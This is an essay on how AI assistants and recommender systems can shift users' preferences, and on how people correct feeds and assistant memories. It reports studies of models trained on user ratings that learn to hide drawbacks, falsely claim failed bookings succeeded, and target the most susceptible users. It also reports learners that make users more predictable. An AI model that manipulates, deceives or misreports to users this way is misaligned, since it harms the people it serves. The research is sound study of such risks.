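Suppose a user tells an assistant that they want to read demanding books. The assistant mostly recommends easy ones, because people finish them. The user enjoys them, and after a few months no longer wants anything difficult. The profile entry "likes easy books" is now current and correct, but only because the user has changed to fit it, so its accuracy doesn't show that the assistant served them well. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that judging systems by whether they satisfy expressed preferences can't distinguish those that respect people's agency from those that shape what people want.

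A record of the options the assistant offered helps when only the profile has drifted. Here the user's taste has changed too, so someone has to decide whether the old taste or the new one should count.

### Which preferences should count

Suppose one month of easy books changes the user's taste permanently, and that without the assistant they would choose their own books and keep their original taste. The table illustrates the difficulty with invented numbers for how much they value a month of each kind of reading.

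| | Demanding books | Easy books | Books they choose alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their original taste | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| By their changed taste | 1 | 8 | 4 |

Demanding books give the user 5 points of satisfaction a month, or 60 over a year. Easy books give 2 in the first month and 8 in each of the other eleven, for a total of 90. An assistant that maximizes satisfaction as the user feels it at the time will therefore recommend easy books, even though the user would have objected at the start.

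Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal model of such cases. In the standard model of an agent's decisions, the Markov decision process, the agent takes an action a_t in a state s_t, reaches a new state and receives a reward from a fixed function R. Carroll and colleagues add θ_t, the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions at time t, and let the agent's actions change it. The next state and the next θ both depend on the current ones and on the action. The agent's total reward over H steps is

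R_θ(s_0, a_0, s_1) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H),

and the designer has to choose which θ to use at each step. The model assumes that the agent already knows what the user would want in every condition and how each action would change them. A more accurate profile therefore wouldn't settle the choice.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and test them on small invented cases. In one, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. In a third, clickbait pleases a user briefly and then makes them distrust the recommendations.

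| Preferences the agent serves | What it recommends to the reader | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | Easy books | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Those the user ends up with | Easy books | It does the same to Bob, even when it plans only one step ahead |
| Those the user started with | Demanding books | It makes Derek an unhappy poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
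| Those the user would have had without the agent | Demanding books | It also makes Derek a poet |
| Those of each moment, provided the agent leaves their development unchanged | Demanding books | In most of the cases it can do nothing at all |
| Those of the next moment only | Demanding books | It chooses clickbait |
| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Depends on the set | Somebody must make that judgment, and Derek's ambition shows that serving the set can still lead the user away from it |
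| All those the user could have, with none worse off than without the agent | Nothing | It forbids any help that one possible self would reject |

The last objective is the most cautious. In the reading example, at least two-thirds of the books must be demanding to satisfy the original taste as well as having no assistant would, but at most four-sevenths can be demanding to do the same for the changed taste. No mix meets both conditions, so the assistant has to stay silent. The same rule would stop it from encouraging someone who dreads exercise but would come to love it. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can keep the numbers in Bob's case and change the story so that the influence looks desirable. A formula that uses only the numbers gives the same result for both stories.

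Existing systems pursue different ones of these objectives, usually implicitly. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement roughly serve the user's preferences at each moment, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to serving the preferences they end up with. An assistant that follows an old profile serves the preferences the user had when the profile was made. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes personalization for treating currently inferred preferences as a static target.

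Faster updating solves only part of this problem. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains a model continuously on its conversations. When the researchers reversed a user's preference, the model soon reversed its behaviour. This is a good remedy for stale preferences, but the researchers had defined the preferences themselves, so the test couldn't show whether the model would influence a person's wishes while learning them.

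Whether an agent changes the user's preferences also depends on how far ahead it plans. In the reading example, an assistant that considers only the next month recommends demanding books, and easy books come out ahead only from the third month. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that serves the preferences of each moment and plans far enough ahead will cause a change in the user if the change is irreversible and leads to higher average satisfaction in the long run than any course that avoids it. Short planning isn't a reliable safeguard, though, because a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

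### When a predictable user is worth more

A system can also gain from changing its users even when its designers only want accurate predictions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning more about its readers, or by making their tastes more uniform and driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

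Krueger and colleagues built a minimal test of whether a learning method will exploit the second route. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its error is the squared distance from the true values. The expected error for each number is its variance plus the square of the prediction, so the best prediction is 0. But the researchers added a loophole that makes the first number exactly 0 at the next step whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second. Using the loophole adds about 0.25 to the current error and removes σ², the variance of the first number, from the next error, so it lowers the total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

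Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never used the loophole, because ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to use the loophole had lower errors later, so they were more likely to be kept and copied. In large populations, learners often used the loophole, although the measure of success had not changed.

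In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also moved readers' interests faster and further. The extra movement appeared only in recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, apparently because weaker ones couldn't exploit the opportunity to change readers' interests. Rotating learners between separate groups of users, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, worked in the minimal tests but not in the news service. The simulation assumed that showing an article always increases interest in its topic, so it can't show how easily real readers change. But it suggests a risk for assistants. A company that tries several versions and keeps the one with the most satisfied users after three months is also selecting for delayed effects, even if it trained each version only to give good answers.

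One response is to estimate how a system would change its users' preferences and penalize it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of past choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then valued each recommendation by the preferences users had at that moment, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items, which approximate what they would prefer without the recommender.

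The simulated users in this test chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, which made them more profitable to serve. The table shows the results for recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
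| Plans for the long term and counts all three values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term planner scored highest by users' current preferences because it had shifted those preferences to the ones easiest to satisfy. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. Counting all three values prevented most of this shift but reduced the value by current preferences by about 30 percent. The third recommender improved on the other two values partly because it was trained on them. Applying the method to real people would require a correct account of how their choices reveal their preferences, which the simulation supplied.

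A penalty of this kind can also discourage good changes, since a user who learns to enjoy difficult poetry has also moved away from their initial preferences. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They usually prefer removing the incentive to change people, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

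### Language models trained on approval

Some developers want to train language models on user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, because it is free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training could teach. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users.

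In one setting, users were deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In another setting, an attempt to book a ticket failed without the user being able to see it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When a second model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

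In one experiment, the model held conversations resembling therapy and was given background about each user. Only 2 percent of the users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to encourage the behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background didn't describe the 2 percent as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. An assistant's memory could supply similar cues, so a profile that helps it serve a user could also help it learn which users it can influence.

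These experiments show that a model can learn to influence people's choices and ratings, but they didn't measure lasting changes in what anyone wanted. Williams and colleagues also ran theirs without real users. They argue that even a few people who rate answers this way would be enough to teach a model the behaviour.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real ratings. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these three effects received a thumbs-up more often than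 average.

Training directly on such ratings could therefore reward this conduct. But the researchers also tested a standard preference model, which predicts people's judgments and supplies the reward in training. When they used it to choose among up to 32 answers to prompts designed to bring out the problem, the share of disempowering answers changed little. The incentive in Anthropic's training may thus be much weaker than in the simulations, although this preference model wouldn't correct the problem either.

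### Beliefs that return as confirmation

An assistant can also strengthen what a user believes by repeating it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who consult the same AI about an unknown quantity. The AI learns from their opinions and reports a combined estimate. Each person treats this estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own opinion twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

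Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means counting the other's opinion as much as one's own. Everyone eventually learns the true value if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but becomes confident in a false one if it is greater than 1. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to produce a false belief. With one person and a private assistant, λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1, so in this model a false belief takes hold only if at least one of them gives the other's opinion more weight than its own.

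Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a language model and had them consult an AI that summarized their views on a contested topic. Over 200 rounds, their opinions converged near one extreme. Evidence from real conversations is weaker. In a year of chats by 167,062 people, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in their messages narrowed among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users. The trend in this range turned downward when new versions of the models were released, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But when the researchers followed heavy users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant decline. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it concerns beliefs across a population, so it doesn't show that a profile has locked in one person's tastes.

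### What trials with people have found

The best evidence that using an assistant changes what people want is about how much they want the assistant itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent.

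The researchers randomly assigned the subject of the conversations, so they could check whether it made a difference.

| Subject of daily conversations | Change in share choosing an AI | Change in share choosing a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | +11.6 points | −10.3 points |
| Anything the participant liked | +9.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Not personal | −1.2 points | −1.5 points |

A shorter experiment gave a similar result. Participants first chose whether to talk about an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then were randomly assigned to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Some people who had originally chosen a human preferred an AI after talking to one.

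These are stated preferences, and the researchers didn't track whom participants later turned to. The change also isn't necessarily bad. After the short conversation, people thought the AI was more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, which is a good reason to want it more. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study that found the effect in its title, which few people would choose in advance.

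A personal profile may not be necessary for such changes. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot and found it more useful over successive sessions whether or not it had been personalized. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether a profile shifts people's tastes towards what it already records. The evidence for that effect still comes from simulations, and evidence from real people will be hard to get. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled trials typically last only weeks, while field studies can follow people for longer but can't establish causes.

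### Choosing for someone who will change

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices, such as whether to have a child, lead to experiences that people can't properly imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. Their present preferences are then a poor guide to how much they would value the new life, and their future preferences depend on what they choose. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become. Since an assistant can describe the options but can't supply that wish, it has a reason to leave such choices to the user.

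In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should compare options by taking a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. In the reading example, demanding books leave the user's taste unchanged, so every self on that path values them at 5. Easy books are worth 2 to the original self and 8 to the later ones. If the later selves have total weight w, the average for easy books is 2(1 − w) + 8w, which exceeds 5 when w is more than one half. Giving each month of the year equal weight makes w eleven-twelfths and favours easy books. A user who gives more weight to their long-held ambition could reach the opposite answer. The method makes the disagreement precise, but an assistant that set the weights itself would be deciding how much the user's ambition matters.

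Under another standard, *endorsement on reflection*, a change is acceptable if the user would approve of it after learning how it came about and having time to think. This explains why a good argument differs from a trick. Someone persuaded by evidence can usually still agree after learning how it persuaded them, but the reader may be annoyed to learn that the assistant recommended easy books only because people finish them.

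But the person reflecting may already have been changed by the influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. It soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up content with fast food. She approves of the result, though she would have been horrified by it beforehand. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raise a related problem for policies that aim to make people better off by their own judgment. If people would come to approve of whichever option a policy steers them towards, their approval can't show which option was better.

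Sharma and colleagues found real cases in which later approval was a poor guide. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said the words weren't their own. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs that Claude validated, including conspiracy theories, still held them and expressed no regret. Waiting for complaints would have missed most of these false beliefs, though it would have caught the regretted messages.

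The main reply to these worries is that every adviser changes people. Teachers try to give students new interests, and therapists help patients want different things. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence may be the whole point of an educational or therapeutic assistant, and Sharma and colleagues don't count a change in behaviour as harmful in itself. So influence alone can't be the fault. Unlike a good teacher, the reading assistant ignored what the user had asked for without telling them, and chose easy books because they made the user easier to satisfy.

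An assistant could avoid much of this by explaining the likely effect and asking whether the user wants it. It should ask before recommending the first easy book, because a few months later its recommendations will already have shaped the user's answer.

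## How people correct recommender profiles

An assistant that asks before changing a user's profile gives the user a chance to object. Recommender systems rarely ask, so users who disagree with a system's inferences about them have to correct them afterwards. Video and social media services have offered buttons for this for years, so researchers know more about how people correct recommenders than about how they correct assistants.

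### What each control changes

The simplest control lets a user reject a single item. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that hiding a post removes it for good and helps to limit similar content. The system decides what counts as similar, so a user who watched dozens of cooking videos before a dinner party and now wants no more of them can't tell whether hiding one rejects that recipe or food in general.

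Users can also delete the evidence of an interest, for example by removing the cooking videos from their watch history. Likes, subscriptions and other videos that they watched only because the system recommended them may still indicate the same interest.

Newer controls let users declare their interests. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes "Your Algorithm", which shows an AI-written summary of the topics behind a user's recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each. It started with Reels, the app's short videos, in December 2025 and covered the whole app by June 2026. TikTok has sliders for more than ten broad categories such as "Dance" and "Food & Drinks", according to ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content*. Lindsey Gamble's *TikTok's New 'Manage Topics' Feature Lets Users Fine-Tune Their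 For You Feed* says the sliders may take time to work and affect only the For You feed, the app's main stream of videos. Categories this broad give users little control over scope, so someone who turns down "Food & Drinks" to get rid of recipes may lose restaurant reviews too.

Some declared interests expire. Users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, can ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*. YouTube lets people describe a custom feed in words, and PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt* reports that the description expires after 30 days without use. Expiry dates are a good way to keep temporary requests from becoming permanent. However, YouTube warns that videos watched in the custom feed are added to the ordinary watch history and may influence the main recommendations,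 so a temporary request can still change the profile.

The most drastic controls affect everything at once. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced a reset for people who want a fresh start. Fortune (2024) points out that the reset doesn't delete their data, and that they can also review the accounts they follow and unfollow some. In the European Union, people can instead choose a feed that doesn't use their profile, which avoids the profile's mistakes without correcting them.

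### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

Companies publish little about how their systems use this feedback, so researchers mostly judge the controls by what the service recommends afterwards. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?*, which used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group that determined whether the button sent YouTube a "Dislike", a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel", a removal from the watch history, or nothing.

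The researchers paired each rejected video with the recommendations that followed it and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Research assistants labelled about 40,000 pairs, and a model trained on those labels estimated the rest. All four kinds of feedback reduced bad recommendations, but each prevented less than half of them.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used 140 automated accounts. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. This raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11 percent to 20–37 percent. Each account then tried 40 times to remove the topic, using the same method each time. The topic's share did not change significantly for accounts that only refreshed the page.

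The table compares the two studies, using the percentages that Engadget reported for Mozilla's.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (volunteers) | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage (automated accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Removal from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The studies nearly agree on "Don't recommend channel" but differ widely on "Not interested". Repetition probably explains much of the difference. Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos on any subject as they saw them, while the automated accounts kept rejecting videos on one topic. If each click removed 11 percent of the unwanted videos that remained, 18 clicks would remove 88 percent, since 1 − 0.89¹⁸ ≈ 0.88.

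The volunteers also kept using YouTube normally. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* acknowledges that what people watched after a rejection may have justified similar recommendations, and that one click needn't suppress a whole topic. The automated accounts were only hours old, so the new feedback had no long history to overcome.

How well the controls work also depends on where the recommendations appear. The 88 percent applies only to the homepage. Liu and colleagues found that no control significantly changed the suggestions beside a video while it played. Those suggestions seem to depend mostly on the video itself. Mozilla's figures cover both places, and Mozilla also found the controls somewhat less effective beside the video.

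The two studies' different rankings of the buttons are harder to explain. In the automated accounts, "Don't recommend channel" removed almost everything from the rejected channels, but videos on the same topic from other channels still filled 16 to 24 percent of the homepage. "Not interested" left 10 percent or less. The broader signal might therefore work better after many clicks and the more specific one after a few. But among Mozilla's volunteers, "Don't recommend channel" worked best even when the researchers counted only videos from other channels, which this explanation doesn't predict.

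Deleting watched videos from an account's history did not always remove their topic from its recommendations. The automated accounts deleted as many videos as they had watched, and for three topics this reduced the topic's share of the homepage to 4 percent or less. Antitheism videos still made up 24 percent, down from 32 percent. Each figure comes from only 50 recommendations, so the difference between topics could be partly chance.

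### A newer test on TikTok

Both YouTube studies used data from 2022 or earlier, and the service has changed since. The most detailed recent test is of TikTok. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the app on simulated phones and found a way to copy one account's viewing history to another. They could then treat accounts with identical histories differently and compare what TikTok showed each one.

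Each original account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic among the next 200 in its feed. The topic soon made up 38 to 45 percent of the feed. In an account that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5 percent and the other two topics 1.5 percent each.

In a first trial with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the next 200 videos shown to copies of the account that kept watching them. The share was 16 percent for copies that skipped them and 4.75 percent for copies that marked each one "Not interested", about the same as for an account with no interest in cooking. In 15 further experiments across the three topics, the button worked significantly better than skipping in ten, with no significant difference in the other five. The button might work even better in ordinary use, because these accounts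 watched each video before rejecting it, which also signaled interest to TikTok.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. They counted a relapse when one of these accounts received significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
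| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse can be appropriate. If a user has rediscovered cooking, the feed should show cooking videos again. But if someone trying to stop gambling watches betting videos in a moment of weakness, that could bring them back to the feed. TikTok can't distinguish these cases by viewing alone, though the button seems to leave a stronger record than skipping does. The lower rate for sports betting may simply reflect how rare such videos are, since users can't start watching them again unless TikTok shows them one.

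The accounts followed one topic and rejected it with perfect consistency, which few people do. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) argues that audits of the app are hard to reproduce and that their results hold only briefly. It also reports that no one had yet audited Instagram or YouTube's short videos.

Evidence on the newest controls is mostly informal. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter changed some preferred topics and was surprised by how quickly the recommendations adjusted, although Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. One person's trial can't show whether the change lasts, or whether an old interest returns after a few careless clicks. Researchers could test both topic controls and resets more rigorously with copied accounts like those used on TikTok.

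### Feeds without a profile

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling. Tubefilter (2023) reported that TikTok's version would show videos popular in the user's area and videos from accounts they follow. People who use such an option to escape one wrong entry in their profile therefore have to give up all the correct ones too. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* notes that people disagree about how useful a wholly non-personalized feed is.

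Digital rights groups argue that platforms make the option hard to use. In a complaint, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) and three other organisations accuse Meta of making it counter-intuitive to choose such a feed on Facebook and Instagram, and of preventing users from setting it as the default. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, has filed a similar complaint against YouTube.

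In a case that the Dutch group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta, the court held that a user's choice of a non-profiled feed must last. *Ineffective by design* (DSA Observatory, 2026) reports that Meta's apps required users to select that feed again each time they opened them. The court found that this causes "choice fatigue", and that a user who moves between sections of an app hasn't deliberately chosen to return to a profiled feed. A correction that expires without the user's knowledge is very different from one the user sets to last three days.

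There seems to be no published count of how many people use these feeds. In a survey of 6,217 people in six countries, about 20 percent said they would opt out of personalized recommendations. Fewer will probably opt out in practice if the setting is hard to find or keeps turning off.

### Correcting a profile indirectly

Many people try to change what a service recommends without using its controls. *Teachable agents for end user empowerment in personalized feed curation* describes users forming "folk theories" of how a feed works and trying to teach it through their clicks. In Mozilla's survey of 2,757 participants, many used trial and error, with limited success.

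Skipping is the easiest method, and on TikTok it roughly halved the share of cooking videos. But people also skip videos because they are busy or have already seen them, so a skip is weaker evidence than a rejection. Watching something else can also help. When Liu and colleagues used their accounts to watch politically neutral news, the unwanted topic's share of the homepage fell by 38 percent on average, though the fall was statistically significant for only two of the four topics.

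Searching works well for adding an interest. For Kaplan and colleagues' accounts, 25 search results and some consistent viewing were enough to fill much of the feed with a topic. Searching does little for someone who wants less of a subject and has no particular replacement in mind.

Private windows and second accounts keep new evidence out of a profile but don't correct what is already there. Someone who stays signed out in a private window can look up a present for a friend without adding the search to their account's history. A second account starts without the old mistakes, but also without anything the service had learned correctly, and it may not be completely separate from the first. Before creating new accounts, Kaplan and colleagues reset each simulated phone's advertising identifier and the app's data, in case TikTok used them to carry information over.

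### How many people use the controls

The best figures on how often people reject recommendations come from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a sample of 27,000 users over one month in 2022. About 29 percent clicked "Do not recommend" or "Report" on at least one video. Of those, 60 percent did so for fewer than one video in a thousand. The median user in this group watched 4,623 videos that month and at that rate would have rejected at most four.

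The survey by Liu and colleagues helps explain why use is low. They asked 300 American adults about YouTube's controls, kept the answers of the 274 who passed every attention check, and weighted them to match the age and gender of YouTube's adult users.

| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Average rating of how well it worked (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
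| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Deletion from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The survey's usage figures cover only people who knew of the control and had received recommendations they didn't want. Most of them had tried "Not interested", but 44 percent of all respondents hadn't known it existed. The survey's high percentages count anyone who had ever used a control, so they are compatible with Kuaishou's logs, which show that people rarely use one.

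People rated "Don't recommend channel" highest, perhaps because it is easy to see whether a channel has stopped appearing. "Not interested" worked best in the automated accounts, but a user who clicks it once and then sees another video on the same subject may conclude that it does nothing.

Controls over advertising profiles appear to have similar problems. Kaplan and colleagues argue that people rarely adopt controls over unwanted content because the controls are hard to use or ineffective, citing research that includes studies of Facebook's advertising settings.

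### Whether low use means that people are content

One explanation for these figures is that most people are satisfied. Social Media Today argues that users want convenience and expect services to learn from their behaviour, so few will use detailed controls even if they say they want them. Skipping a bad video takes less effort than opening a menu, and it partly works. On this view, the 71 percent of Kuaishou users who rejected nothing in a month had few complaints.

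The other explanation is that the controls are hidden and seem not to work. TikTok's "Not interested" button appears only when a user opens the share menu or holds a finger on the video. De Toni and colleagues found that about 8 percent of the Kuaishou users who gave negative feedback later saw a video they had already rejected. They also found that people watched about as much of the videos they rejected as of other videos. A system that relies on viewing time would therefore miss many of these objections.

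In the most direct test, run by Mozilla, volunteers whose extension showed a "Stop Recommending" button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave far more feedback than the rest. Among people who gave 50 pieces or fewer, the difference was significant, at 50 versus 23 per 1,000 videos, although selecting people by how much feedback they gave could bias the comparison. The button did not reduce how much people watched.

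The volunteers had joined a project about unwanted recommendations, so they were probably less satisfied with their recommendations than most users. An easier button would give satisfied users little reason to complain more often. The result shows that inconvenience suppresses feedback from people who have complaints, but it does not show how many other users have them.

Instagram may soon provide a broader test. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) describes prototypes that would let users open "Your Algorithm" by pulling down on the feed or swiping up on a video. A sharp rise in use after such a change would be strong evidence that many people had wanted the control but hadn't found it or bothered to open it. Until then, a lack of complaints shouldn't count as confirmation that a recommender's profile is right, because people who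 don't know about a control won't use it even when the profile is wrong.

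## How people correct an assistant's memory

People can tell an assistant in words what it has got wrong, whereas they have to correct a feed with buttons and sliders. However, the same error may be in several places, including saved notes, a summary, old chats and connected apps, and correcting it in one can leave the others unchanged.

### The controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Suppose a user has given up cycling, but ChatGPT keeps treating them as a cyclist. The simplest remedy is to tell ChatGPT in a chat that they no longer cycle. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also describes a summary of remembered information, which users can open under Settings > Personalization > Memory. There they can type a correction, or highlight the sentence about cycling and correct it.

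The summary may also offer the option "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to the information without deleting its source. This suits a true fact that the user finds painful, such as a breakup. It suits a false one less well, because the assistant's references to it may be the only sign that the profile is still wrong.

When an answer draws on personal information, a list called "Sources" may appear below it. The user can open the chat, memory, file or email that contributed, delete it in some cases, or mark it as not relevant. The list is probably the most useful control for tracing an error, because the user can start from the wrong answer.

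Removing the cycling entry completely takes several steps, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats. A saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. OpenAI advises users to delete both and to remove the information from anywhere else it is stored. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

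Deleting everything to remove one outdated fact is excessive, since the chat about cycling gear may contain other things the user wants to keep. But if the user only corrects the entry, the old chat remains available to ChatGPT's background synthesis. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how ChatGPT weighs a correction against older chats when it next updates the profile.

Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Someone who switches memory off and on for a fresh start could therefore get much of the old profile back. Temporary chats don't create memories, and users can choose beforehand whether such a chat draws on existing ones. If they later save the chat, it becomes a regular chat that ChatGPT can learn from.

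According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude stores what it remembers as a list of topics, and users can read, edit or delete each one. They can also ask Claude in a chat to change its memory, and the change takes effect in the next conversation. In the older version, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the memory summary. In the current version, entries made from a deleted conversation remain until the user deletes them too.

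Users can pause or reset Claude's memory. Pausing keeps the entries but stops Claude from using or adding to them, while resetting deletes them permanently. Users can also turn memory off for one chat, though Anthropic notes that Claude can still find that chat when it searches past conversations. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* describes a stricter option that keeps a conversation out of both memory and chat history. Anthropic still retains the conversation for 30 days by default.

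Gemini has separate controls for notes that users ask it to save and for what it learns from chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to edit or delete the notes. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information in it. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, reports that an activity log has largely replaced Gemini's list of memories. To remove one wrong inference, a user may therefore have to work out which chat led to it and delete the whole chat. Deleting information from a connected app, such as an email from Gmail, may not affect Gemini for days.

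### Who uses the controls

Most of the evidence comes from interviews and small tests, which don't measure how often people correct an assistant's memory in everyday use. In a larger study, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini whether they had known about the memory feature, and asked those with stored memories whether they planned to remove any. But the study was about how personalization changes a model's answers, and the paper doesn't report the responses to these questions.

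For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT. Some believed memory lasted only for a single conversation. One didn't know whether the feature existed, and another had switched it on but never opened the page for managing it.

Such misunderstandings can lead people to try the wrong fix. Some users start a new chat when an assistant keeps following a bad instruction. This works if the instruction is only in the current conversation, but an instruction saved in long-term memory will still apply in the new one.

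The best evidence of how people correct an assistant's memory comes from *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15 Americans who used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an assistant to forget something. Each participant used a mock assistant with 12 saved memories and eight earlier chats. They sent it a prepared message containing personal information, then had to imagine that they didn't want the assistant to keep that information.

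Only three participants found the memory settings on their own. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information, and two deleted the chat. The other three tried something else in the conversation or took no action that the researchers could classify.

The participants knew there was something to remove, so people may find the settings even less often in ordinary use. But the mock assistant was new to them. The task also involved true information they wanted to keep private, and people may put less effort into correcting an outdated taste in hotels than into hiding a health problem.

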